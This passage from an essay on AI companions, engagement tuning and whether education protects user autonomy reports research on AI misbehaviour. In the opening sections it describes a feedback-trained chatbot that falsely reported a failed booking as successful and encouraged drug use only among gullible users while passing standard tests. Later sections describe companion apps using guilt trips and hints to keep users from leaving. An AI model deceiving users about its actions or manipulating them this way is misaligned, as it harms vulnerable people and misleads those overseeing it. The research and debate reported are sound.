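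Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other models playing users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so after training it often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs and rewarded it for encouraging them to give in, which it was doing within a few rounds of training.

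The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that as few as 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in this small group and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. If real systems behave like this, tuning will do most harm to the people who already find it hardest to refuse, and averages across all users will not show it.

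Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

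The study used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. It therefore shows what training on exploitable feedback can do to a model, but not how common such feedback is.

Five months later, OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and endorsed doubtful plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Small trials with users had gone well before the release, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The episode shows that people can approve of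 individual replies from a system its own developer considers too agreeable, but it can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings, because OpenAI made several changes at once.

Later measurements suggest that milder sycophancy is widespread. For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received sycophantic advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the advice more highly and were more willing to use the model again.

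The "dependence" in that title means trust and a willingness to return, which is closer to liking than to an inability to stop. But sycophancy can still affect refusal. If Carol asks her AI companion whether she spends too much time talking to it, a flattering answer may persuade her that she doesn't, and she would then see less reason to leave even though she still could.

### What companions reply when users say goodbye

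Carol's companion is fictional, but real ones send similar messages. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In records from three chatbots, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations included a farewell, and the share rose above half among some of the longest ones. A farewell is a sign that the user is about to leave, and the app can still reply before they do.

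The researchers then sent 200 farewells to each of six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion before saying goodbye. Across five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used at least one tactic the researchers classed as emotional manipulation. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon or said they needed the user. Others hinted at something the user would miss, and a few described physically stopping the user from going. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, used none of these tactics.

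This audit shows what the apps sent but not why. A companion might plead because its developer wrote a needy character, because the model was trained on a lot of romantic fiction, or because tuning had rewarded pleading. Chai had the lowest rate of the five even though its developer had openly tuned it for engagement two years earlier. Advertising doesn't explain the pattern either, since PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements.

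To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then send a farewell. Jessie's reply varied at random. Participants could leave after reading it or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average time before leaving (seconds) | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 |
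| A plea that she exists only for the user | 42 | 0.93 |
| A complaint that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| A hint that she has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 |

The hint produced about 16 times as many messages as the neutral goodbye, partly because hardly anyone answered the neutral goodbye, while people had to answer the hint to hear the rest. The plea, which is closest to the lonely message Carol received, kept people only 26 seconds longer than the neutral goodbye. That is far less than her forty minutes, but the participants had only just met Jessie.

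The researchers asked participants how they had felt on reading the reply. Curiosity explained much of the response to the hint, and anger led people to reply to all five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain the extra messages. Neither did guilt, which the researchers had thought unlikely to matter in such a short acquaintance. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which participants had written back. In about three quarters of these, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and 43% of participants replied politely, including one who told Jessie that she had been "more than enough".

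Most of these people still intended to leave and were delayed by politeness, curiosity or irritation. The experiment therefore measured a brief obstacle to refusing, and provides no evidence that participants lost the ability to refuse. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. Both conversations were too short to show much about someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

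In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated the imaginary company behind it. The plea and the arm-grabbing made them much more likely to say they would stop using the app, but the hint did not. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to avoid guilt trips, but much less reason to avoid the hint, which kept people longest.

### Users who hand over their decisions

A chatbot could also weaken people's control over their lives by making decisions they would otherwise have made themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, using software that summarises conversations while protecting users' privacy. They searched for conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their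 own values. They call these outcomes "disempowerment".

Severe cases were rare, and the most common type, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. In one pattern, users spent 50 to 100 or more exchanges asking the AI what to say to a romantic interest, and it gave them the exact words and told them how many hours to wait before sending. In another, users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions. Some people later regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, and "it wasn't me" was a recurring comment.

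Sharma and colleagues say their definition of disempowerment "concerns outcomes, not capacities". Someone who sends a love letter that a chatbot wrote, for example, may be able to write one themselves. The researchers also saw only single conversations, so they mostly measured the potential for a bad outcome and could not observe whether people became less able to decide for themselves over time.

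The study's most important finding for engagement tuning is that, in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. A developer who trained on these ratings alone would therefore risk rewarding the behaviour that worried the researchers. They also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

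The share of rated conversations with these problems appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why. The models had changed, but the kinds of people who leave ratings, or how much users trusted AI, may have changed too.

### Trials of daily use

Dependence develops over weeks or months, so testing for it requires following the same people over time. In the best-known trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants answered questions about loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

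In a trial by MIT and OpenAI, people who used a chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, cites this research as showing that heavy use is linked to "the opposite of what users typically seek". The trial measured dependence directly, but did not establish that using a chatbot more causes it. The type of chatbot and conversation were randomised, but participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

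Another trial came closer to randomising a behaviour that engagement tuning might change. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues adjusted how strongly an AI model sought a relationship with its users, in experiments with 3,532 people. Participants found moderately relationship-seeking models the most appealing. Over a month, the appeal of such models faded, but signs of attachment grew and people became more inclined to seek AI companionship. The researchers found no benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

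This is the most worrying result for Carol, because it separates wanting from liking. If people want something more while enjoying it less, enjoyment can't fully explain why they return. Many theories of addiction describe a similar split. But wanting to continue is different from being unable to stop, and someone may have good reasons to keep up a relationship, such as a marriage, that has become less exciting.

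Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests attachment. The UK's AI Security Institute found that during Character.ai outages, many posts on a Reddit forum about the service described anxiety, depression and other symptoms resembling withdrawal. Those who post there are probably among the most attached users, so this shows that some people depend on companions but not how many. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a survey of British people aged 18 to 24, found that about half of those who had tried an AI companion used one regularly. Only one in four said they trusted their companion "completely" or "quite a bit". Regular use without much trust could be a habit, but it could equally be entertainment, which doesn't require trust.

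### Experiments on ranked social feeds

Social media companies have tuned their products for engagement for much longer than chatbot companies have, and researchers have tested the effects of removing that tuning. A recommender system selects and orders the posts in a ranked feed, while a chronological feed shows the newest posts first.

For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms than people who kept the ranked feed, but the researchers found no significant change in their political attitudes. Ranking evidently holds people's attention, but the experiment did not show whether it does so by choosing more interesting posts or by making it harder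 to stop scrolling.

Asking people what they think of the posts helps to separate these explanations. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for people with those they would have seen in chronological order. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its political posts, which were angrier and more hostile to the other side. On politics, the algorithm was therefore giving people more of what they reacted to but did not say they wanted. For other posts, the results give some support to the companies' claim that engagement reflects what people like.

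A later experiment suggests that a feed can keep influencing users after they leave it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from a chronological to a ranked feed increased engagement and moved some political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching the other way did not move opinions back. One likely reason is that users kept following conservative activists they had found through the ranked feed.

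These people were able to give up the ranked feed, so the experiment doesn't show a lost capacity to refuse. But giving it up did not undo its earlier influence on what they read. Christman's test is whether they would still want to follow those accounts if they knew how they had come to see them. The comparison with AI companions is imperfect because a feed can't reply when a user says goodbye.

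### What Ofcom found about children

Children have had less practice than adults at ending awkward conversations, and are still forming the values they would use to decide when to stop. In November 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions, alongside new survey results. According to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), children are ahead of adults in adopting chatbots, and some in both groups use them for companionship.

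Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents. Among the children who used chatbots, 53% used them for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* adds that 35% of child users used them daily. DIGIT describes earlier Ofcom research in which 11% of children aged 8 to 17 had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". The surveys asked different questions, so the 11% and 9% figures don't show that companionship is becoming less common.

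These figures show that a minority of British children use chatbots for company, but not that those children like the chatbot too much, depend on it or struggle to stop. The 9% may include a child who talks to a fictional pirate for fun, and may exclude one who asks a chatbot for advice about a friend every night but doesn't think of it as company.

The discussion paper covers how a relationship develops over many conversations, as well as single harmful messages. It highlights the goodbye study, but as Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Companions Can Emotionally Manipulate Children* (2026) points out, that study's audit tested how the apps behaved and its experiments recruited adults. Any conclusion about children is therefore an inference.

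The inference is reasonable because a child may more easily believe that a companion needs her. Children of the Digital Age compares companions with the Tamagotchi, an electronic pet from the 1990s that many children checked constantly because it seemed to need care. De Freitas has since proposed that companions can create attachment in a similar way, by appealing to people's desire to look after others. A child who feels responsible for a companion might find the lonely goodbye much harder to ignore than adults found Jessie's plea. Testing this directly would raise ethical problems, since researchers would have to send guilt-tripping messages to children.

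### Whether users are choosing freely

Defenders of these products can accept most of this evidence and still say that users are choosing freely. Novelists end chapters on cliffhangers, and readers stay up too late and regret it in the morning, but few people conclude that novels have damaged their autonomy. Chai's longer conversations may have been more fun, and Twitter's users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings for disempowering conversations could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. On Dworkin's view, someone who on reflection wants a chatbot to plan her week is still governing her own life.

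This is a good reply to anyone who treats long sessions as proof of harm, but it is less convincing as a defence of the replies to farewells, because a novel does not add a new cliffhanger whenever a particular reader is about to stop. In the second goodbye experiment, people expected to enjoy continuing about equally whether or not Jessie had hinted at having more to say, so the hint kept them there without making the conversation more attractive. Thumbs-up ratings are also weak evidence of what people want on reflection, because people give them before they see the consequences. For example, the people who regretted sending a chatbot's words might well have approved of those words at the time.

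The averages don't settle the matter either. After Jessie's plea, people stayed for 42 seconds on average, but the standard deviation was 91 seconds, so many must have left almost immediately while a few stayed for several minutes. Williams and colleagues' simulation is a reason to expect that real tuning could have equally uneven effects. Defenders could therefore be right that nearly all users are choosing freely, even if critics are right that a few are not.

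None of these studies measured whether people became less able to stop after months of using a tuned system. There is good evidence that engagement tuning keeps people using a system longer and that pleas and hints can delay their departure, and some evidence that relationship-seeking systems increase attachment. The claim that people lose the ability to refuse is plausible for a vulnerable minority but unproven. Testing it would take something like the bedtime experiment with tuned and neutral goodbyes. The closest existing trials test usage limits, mostly on phones and social media.

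## The case for education as the main defence

Carol might have gone to bed on time if she had known why AI companions send sad goodbyes, had decided beforehand how late to stay up, and had practised leaving. People can learn all of this, and supporters of education argue that teaching it, mostly in schools, would protect autonomy better than rules for companies or extra settings for users.

### The argument in steps

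Supporters of education as the main defence argue that autonomy is partly a skill, so it can be taught. They add that people who learn it can also use it with AI systems that no lawmaker foresaw.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the starting claim by describing personal autonomy as a cluster of capacities, including introspection and independent judgement, which often take a lot of life experience to develop. But autonomy is only partly a skill. Raz also requires an adequate range of options, and education can't give Carol the option of talking to a friend who is awake at midnight.

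Some of these capacities are probably much easier to teach than others. A teacher can explain engagement tuning in an afternoon, but resolve and calmness take years to develop and depend a lot on a child's home life.

Education's main advantage over regulation, if the claim holds, is that people can apply what they learn to new tactics. If a law banned apps from guilt-tripping users who say goodbye, a developer could switch to hinting at one more thing to say, the tactic that kept people longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. Someone who has learned to ask why an app sends a message just as she is leaving can question both tactics. But people often fail to apply in one setting what they learned in another, so this is the claim that most needs testing in trials.

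Education should also appeal to sceptics such as Skwire, who dislike experts overriding other people's choices. Banning lonely goodbyes would remove them even for users who enjoy them. Carol would still be free to stay up after a lesson about them, and she would be more likely to know what she is choosing.

### Autonomy as an aim of schooling

Philosophers were arguing about whether schools should teach autonomy long before chatbots existed. R. F. Dearden argued in 1972 that a person is autonomous to the extent that the activity of his own mind is needed to explain what he thinks and does in important parts of his life. By that standard, Carol is less autonomous if a developer could predict her bedtime from the app's settings alone. Dearden thought education should develop this activity of mind.

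In 1980, Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future". A child can't yet choose a career, a religion or a way of life, but adults can take those choices away before she is old enough to make them, so others must protect the right until she can use it. As Schinkel (2010) explains in *Compulsory Autonomy-Promoting Education*, Feinberg did not think the state could properly select the best influences for a child. It could only insist that schools acquaint every child with a great variety of facts and ways of living. Feinberg had parents and governments in mind, but his reasoning extends to companies. An AI companion that a child has talked to every night since she was eight might crowd out friendships and interests that she would later have wanted.

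Eamonn Callan's case for education is mainly political. He holds that a government is legitimate only if autonomous citizens with a sense of justice freely consent to it. Voters who change their minds because a chatbot gave them many claims they could not check would fall short of this. Callan also sees autonomy as a matter of character, requiring virtues such as openness, resoluteness and courage. When a chatbot is pressing someone to change their mind, resoluteness would help them more than another fact about AI.

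Harry Brighouse argues from the interests of the individual that children should learn rational evaluation, because it is a more reliable way of discovering how to live well than the alternatives. But he wants schools to *facilitate* autonomy rather than promote it, which means giving pupils the ability to examine their lives and letting them decide how much to use it. A school following Brighouse would teach a pupil how to assess the place an AI companion has in her life, without pressing her to make a habit of such assessment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Education* (2025) also credits him with the idea that a school's ethos should offer an alternative to the profit-seeking popular culture that dominates pupils' attention.

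The political philosopher John Rawls objected that if a state requires schools to teach autonomy, it fails to respect religious groups whose way of life gives autonomy no special place. Some communitarians, who stress the value of shared traditions, add that autonomy is a local Western ideal. Defenders of autonomy education reply that a minimal form of it would still let children judge whether their parents' way of life suits them. The dispute is probably less serious for lessons about AI, because parents who don't want a school to encourage doubts about their faith may still be happy for it to explain how an app uses guilt to keep their daughter talking.

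Schinkel objects on different grounds. He points out that the philosophers who want to make autonomy education compulsory cite almost no evidence that it works, and that their ideal is too demanding. Few people can reflect critically on their most basic values, and many could not say what those values are. Schinkel prefers a more modest idea of autonomy as control over the state one is in, which nearly everyone has to some degree. This idea fits Carol's case, since she can close an app without examining her basic values. His complaint about evidence is harder to answer, and it applies to AI literacy as much as to the older proposals.

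Michael Hand rejects autonomy as an aim in *Against Autonomy as an Educational Aim* (2006). In one ordinary sense, autonomy means being free to make one's own decisions, which depends on a person's circumstances, not her schooling. In another, it means being inclined to rely on one's own judgement. Hand thinks schools shouldn't instil this inclination, because people often do better to follow someone who knows more. He also rejects several technical senses of the word. Wendelborn replies in *Against Michael Hand’s 'Against Autonomy as An Educational Aim'* (2020) that part of the argument relies on an ambiguity, and suggests two other senses in which autonomy could be an aim. Hand answers in *Autonomy, practical rationality and being at one with oneself* (2020) that neither sense works as an aim.

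Whoever is right about the word "autonomy", Hand has identified a real danger for lessons about AI. A pupil who learned to trust only herself would dismiss a chatbot's lies, but also its sound advice and her doctor's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody has the time or ability to check everything they rely on. Some philosophers therefore want schools to teach people to take responsibility for whom they trust. The better aim for lessons about persuasion is discernment, which means resisting misleading influence while still accepting sound reasons.

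### Teaching and indoctrination

A teacher who warns pupils about manipulative chatbots is also influencing them, and they can't leave a lesson as they could a chatbot. In *What Can we Learn from ‘Postmodern’ Critiques of Education*, Culp raises the possibility that even an innocent-looking education for autonomy involves authoritarian indoctrination, in which case schools would be replacing one threat to autonomy with another.

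Sonia Maria Pavel's *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026) reviews several ways philosophers have proposed to tell teaching from indoctrination. Some philosophers look at the method, and ask whether the teacher instils beliefs without regard for argument or evidence. Others look at the outcome, and ask whether pupils end up unable or unwilling to give up the belief when they meet contrary evidence. A broader approach considers everything that shapes the child, including family and community.

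Each of these applies to a lesson about AI companions. A teacher who describes the goodbye experiments, including how short most of the delays were, passes the test of method, but one who just frightens the class fails it. The lesson fails the test of outcome if it leaves pupils unwilling to consider evidence that a companion helped somebody. On the broader approach, the same lesson could be a useful corrective for a child who otherwise hears only advertisements, but add to the indoctrination of a child whose parents treat all technology as wicked.

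None of these tests is perfect. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Indoctrination* (2022) gives the example of students who are taught that God exists, along with arguments for this and rebuttals to the usual objections. They can engage with criticism, yet many people would still say they were indoctrinated. A school could likewise teach pupils a stock reply to every argument in favour of chatbots. Teachers also can't justify everything by argument, because pupils have to accept some principles of reasoning before they can argue.

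Pavel concludes that nobody can draw a neutral line. Children learn to think critically partly through non-rational processes, such as acquiring a language, picking up habits and becoming attached to people. A primary teacher can't offer opposing views on every poster on the wall, and leaving the walls bare would shape the children too. Pavel thinks talk of indoctrination lets people avoid the harder question of what is worth teaching.

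Her argument is convincing for young children and for an upbringing as a whole. It has less force against a short course that teaches 15-year-olds how companies tune chatbots, because they can already argue and can check much of what the teacher tells them. Many philosophers also think teachers should present as true only what is well established and open other matters to discussion. A teacher could therefore state as fact that some companion apps answer farewells with guilt trips, and let the class debate whether an hour a night with a companion app is a waste of time.

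Pupils should also be free to apply what they have learned to the lesson itself, for example by asking who gains from what the school tells them. Teachers can test themselves in a similar way, using Klenk's idea of careless influence. A teacher who would keep telling a scare story because it works so well, even after finding out that it was false, is manipulating the class.

### What the different approaches train

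To refuse an unwanted influence, a person has to notice it, judge it, have her own reasons to resist it, and act on those reasons. No single kind of teaching covers all four.

AI literacy, the knowledge and skills for understanding, using and judging AI systems, helps mostly with noticing persuasion. For Carol, the most useful part would be learning how engagement tuning works. Pupils could work this out for themselves by comparing two goodbye messages in a spreadsheet and seeing one replace the other. But a guilt trip can still hurt someone who understands where it comes from.

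Inoculation also trains people to notice persuasion. The psychologist William McGuire proposed in the 1960s that people could build up resistance to persuasion, as they do to a virus, by meeting a weakened form of a misleading argument together with its refutation. The treatment usually includes forewarning, which means telling people beforehand that they may face an attempt to persuade them. McGuire's version prepared people for attacks on a particular belief, while newer versions teach techniques that recur across many subjects, such as emotional language and false choices between two options. In the online game *Bad News*, which the psychologists Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden helped to develop, players use such techniques to build a following for fake news. A class studying AI companions might write messages designed to stop a friend from leaving, then name the tactic in each.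 The risk is that pupils learn to see tricks everywhere and can't tell honest messages from manipulative ones.

Media literacy, which is older and broader, teaches people to analyse and judge what they read, watch and share. One of its best-known methods is lateral reading. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University watched historians, undergraduates and professional fact-checkers assess unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a page and study it, and a polished design or an official-looking name often misled them. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to find out what others said about the organisation behind the page.

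Carol could also use lateral reading to check a chatbot's claims, since the chatbot's confidence is little indication of whether they are true. But lateral reading is too slow for a large number of claims, and it doesn't help with a message that contains no factual claim, such as a plea to stay.

Critical ignoring deals with the shortage of time by having people deliberately choose what to leave unread. Anastasia Kozyreva, Wineburg and two colleagues, who used the term in 2023, recommend lateral reading to decide which sources deserve attention, not responding to people who are trying to provoke a reaction, and removing temptations from one's surroundings. Carol might ask the chatbot for its three best points, check those elsewhere and disregard the rest. She might also charge her phone in the kitchen so that she is less tempted to use it.

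In 2017, Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff set out the case for boosting, which explains why skills of this kind should suit people who care about autonomy. A nudge usually works whether or not the person understands it, while a boost gives people a competence they can use as they like. A boost needs their cooperation, and its effects should last after the teaching ends. Suppose a chatbot truthfully tells Carol that a pill doubles the risk of a rare illness. If she has learned to ask what the risk is without the pill, she may find that it rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. She can ask the same question about flights, food or crime.

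An app that dims the screen at midnight nudges Carol to stop, but she loses that nudge if the developer removes the feature or she switches apps. She could instead learn to make a specific plan, such as answering one sad goodbye and then closing the app. That plan would work with any companion, but she would have to remember it when she is tired.

The remaining approach is to have pupils practise reflecting on their own values and saying no. The Philosophy for Children movement, which Matthew Lipman founded, has pupils discuss how to live and give reasons for their answers. Pupils could also write down how much of their week they want to spend with an AI companion and compare it with their actual use. Of all the approaches, rehearsing refusal comes closest to training the capacity to refuse. Some drug education programmes have pupils practise turning down an offer until it no longer feels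 awkward. This might help with AI companions, because many participants in the goodbye experiment replied out of politeness to a chatbot they had known for fifteen minutes.

### What schools now teach

Several guides by international bodies set out what pupils should know about AI, but they contain little about persuasion. The European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a draft AI literacy framework for schools in May 2025 and planned to complete it in 2026. The draft lists 22 competences in four areas: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. None specifically covers systems that try to persuade users or keep them talking.

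Three of the 22 come close. Pupils should be able to recognise the influence of AI in different settings, examine how recommendations can limit their perspective, and explain what AI systems do without describing them as human. The last would help a child see that her AI companion isn't lonely. Under the draft, pupils should also be able to evaluate whether to accept, revise or reject what an AI system produces, but that is mainly about accuracy. Fifteen of the 22 belong to the areas of creating, managing and designing.

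The OECD plans to test media and AI literacy in the 2029 round of PISA, its international assessment of 15-year-olds. Pupils are to work in a simulated environment that includes web pages, social media and AI tools. The test could show how well they judge a source's credibility. Schools may also give the subject more time, because governments pay attention to PISA rankings. But a supervised test can't easily show how pupils behave on their own, such as whether they would close an app at bedtime.

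UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, published two AI competency frameworks in 2024, one for students and one for teachers. Six of the 12 student competencies concern AI techniques and the design of AI systems. The other six concern ethics and what UNESCO calls a human-centred mindset, which includes human agency. A lesson on persuasion would fit naturally under human agency. The teacher framework has 15 competencies and covers similar topics, along with teaching methods and professional development.

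Official guidance in individual countries has a similar emphasis. Northern Ireland's education minister issued guidance on generative AI to schools in May 2026, according to an official answer in McGlone (2026), *Use of Artificial Intelligence in schools*. The guidance has four principles, which cover digitally safe learning, better teaching and assessment, inclusive design, and professional development for staff. None of them mentions manipulation, though a lesson on it could come under digital safety. The minister also plans a pilot with up to 2,000 pupils.

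In Australia, the NSW Department of Education's *Helping parents and carers understand AI in education* gets a little closer. It suggests that families discuss questions such as whether they are paying attention to "what the AI is generating" or just accepting it. Most of the rest concerns privacy, accuracy and fairness. In the United States, according to The Star's *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (2026), many schools teach AI literacy by helping children see chatbots' flaws. That should protect pupils against false claims, but it could leave them less prepared for a system that makes few mistakes and is very enjoyable to talk to.

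One reason for the neglect may be that economic aims have dominated education policy around the world in recent decades, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Employers want people who can use AI productively, but few have much reason to care whether those people can stop using it.

### Shifting the burden to users

The most serious objection to relying on education is that it makes the targets of manipulation responsible for preventing it. Klenk feared that governments would take this easier option. A company could tune its AI companion to guilt-trip users into chatting longer, pay for a few school workshops about the tactic, and blame users who still stayed up late talking to it.

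Defenders of education can answer that teaching people to protect themselves doesn't excuse those who harm them. Police advise people to lock their doors and still arrest burglars. Pupils who understand how AI systems are tuned will also become voters who can demand rules about it. And some systems will always escape the rules, such as freely available models that people run on their own computers.

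These replies show that education is compatible with holding companies responsible, but not that it should be the main defence. Developers have a large advantage over users, since a pupil may get a few hours of lessons while a developer can test messages on thousands of users every night. If pupils learn to recognise one kind of guilt trip, tuning will favour whichever messages still work on them. Teaching general skills instead of particular tricks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

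Education may also be least effective for vulnerable people. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, as few as 2% of users received harmful encouragement, which would be fewer than one pupil on average in a class of 30. Lonely or impulsive pupils may find it hardest to use what they learned. A ban on the practice would protect them without requiring them to do anything.

School lessons would also come too late for adults like Carol, who left school years ago. Compulsory lessons can reach nearly every child, but adults have no equivalent, and those who sign up for a voluntary course on AI are likely to be interested already. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required companies to ensure AI literacy among their staff, but not their customers. Public libraries and broadcasters can reach some of the remaining adults. A school programme that began tomorrow would take decades to cover most of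 the adult population, and by then the systems would be very different. Supporters of education can reply that they want to teach general skills because the systems will change, but this doesn't help adults who never had the lessons.

### AI in the classroom

Schools that use AI chatbots may also expose pupils to the very influence that lessons are supposed to help them resist. Paul Waugh, a British education minister, said in November 2026 that schools should not use AI chatbots (Tes, *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister*, 2026). He was responding to concerns about potential harm, after a Conservative question about the "Wild West of AI chatbots".

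Two weeks earlier, Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026) reported that the government was worried about educational software that uses "gamification" to increase screen time. Gamification means adding features such as points and rewards, and can be a form of engagement tuning. The government was working on a code of practice for these products.

A different concern is that pupils will stop thinking for themselves. Tes' *Ofqual chief warns against 'undiscriminating' AI use in schools* (2026) reported that Sir Ian Bauckham, who heads England's exams regulator, told a conference in October that "outsourcing" pupils' thinking to AI was an "assault" on human potential. If he is right, heavy use of AI in lessons could weaken the independent judgement that AI literacy classes are meant to build.

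Other officials are more enthusiastic. Smith (2026), in *Are kids “guinea pigs for chatbots”?*, reports that Linda McMahon, the American education secretary, thinks AI can transform learning, although evidence of its effectiveness remains limited. England's education department has been running trials of AI tutoring, so Waugh may have meant general chatbots, not every conversational tool. A fellow minister said in March that these trials would produce evidence about attainment (Bailey, 2026, *Education*). A tutor could raise pupils' marks and still make them more dependent on it, so attainment alone can't show whether the tutor is good for their autonomy.

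Philosophers of education have long recognised that pupils learn from more than their lessons. Plato wanted children to grow up among well-made buildings and pictures because these would shape them without their noticing. Educators now use the term "hidden curriculum" for what a school teaches through its rules, materials and surroundings. If a school warns pupils about engagement tuning but sets homework on an app that rewards them for logging in every day, they may well learn more from the app than from the warning.

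Singapore has tried to limit this risk by controlling how pupils use AI in schools. *How will we know if AI safeguards in schools work?* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, reports that younger children learn mainly from print. Older pupils can use an AI learning assistant only when a teacher activates it, and the teacher can cap the number of exchanges. The assistant prompts pupils to think instead of just giving answers. The letter accepts these safeguards as sensible but objects that they "describe intentions rather than outcomes". In February, the education minister acknowledged that his ministry had no local data on whether AI erodes pupils' cognitive abilities, but said it was studying the effects on learning. Questions to Singapore's Ministry of Education (2026) in May asked what the study would measure and when the findings would appear.

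The objection is a good reason to be careful about which AI tools schools adopt, but it doesn't count against teaching pupils about AI. A teacher can hand out a printed conversation with an AI companion and ask the class to find the message meant to keep the user from leaving. Pupils can also practise refusing a companion by having a classmate play its part, and a classmate may be harder to refuse than a chatbot.

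## Whether teaching people about AI protects them

Most evaluations of AI literacy courses ask people how much they think they have learned. Their answers are weak evidence of whether a pupil could resist a chatbot that was trying to change her mind. In a few recent trials, researchers have taught people about AI and then had a persuasive system talk to them. Even a very short lesson seems to make people harder to persuade, but it is less clear whether the lesson improves their judgement, whether the effect lasts, or whether it would help Carol resist a sad goodbye she can already see through.

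### A warning before the conversation

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports the largest of these trials, in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to shift their views. Some participants first read a few sentences warning that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. A control group read no warning.

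In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used facts in some conversations and emotional appeals in others. Before and after the conversation, they answered questions about denser building and zoning, and chose which of two campaign groups should receive $100. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The researchers added a group who read the same warning plus a line stating which answer the chatbot would argue for.

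Across both experiments, people who read a warning shifted 48.1% less than people who didn't (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Naming the chatbot's goal in the warning made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, a general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale, and one that named the goal reduced it by 3.5. This helps teachers, who can't know what a particular chatbot will be trying to do in the future. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) also found that persuasion fell by about half when people saw the chatbot's instructions, though a label identifying it as AI had no effect.

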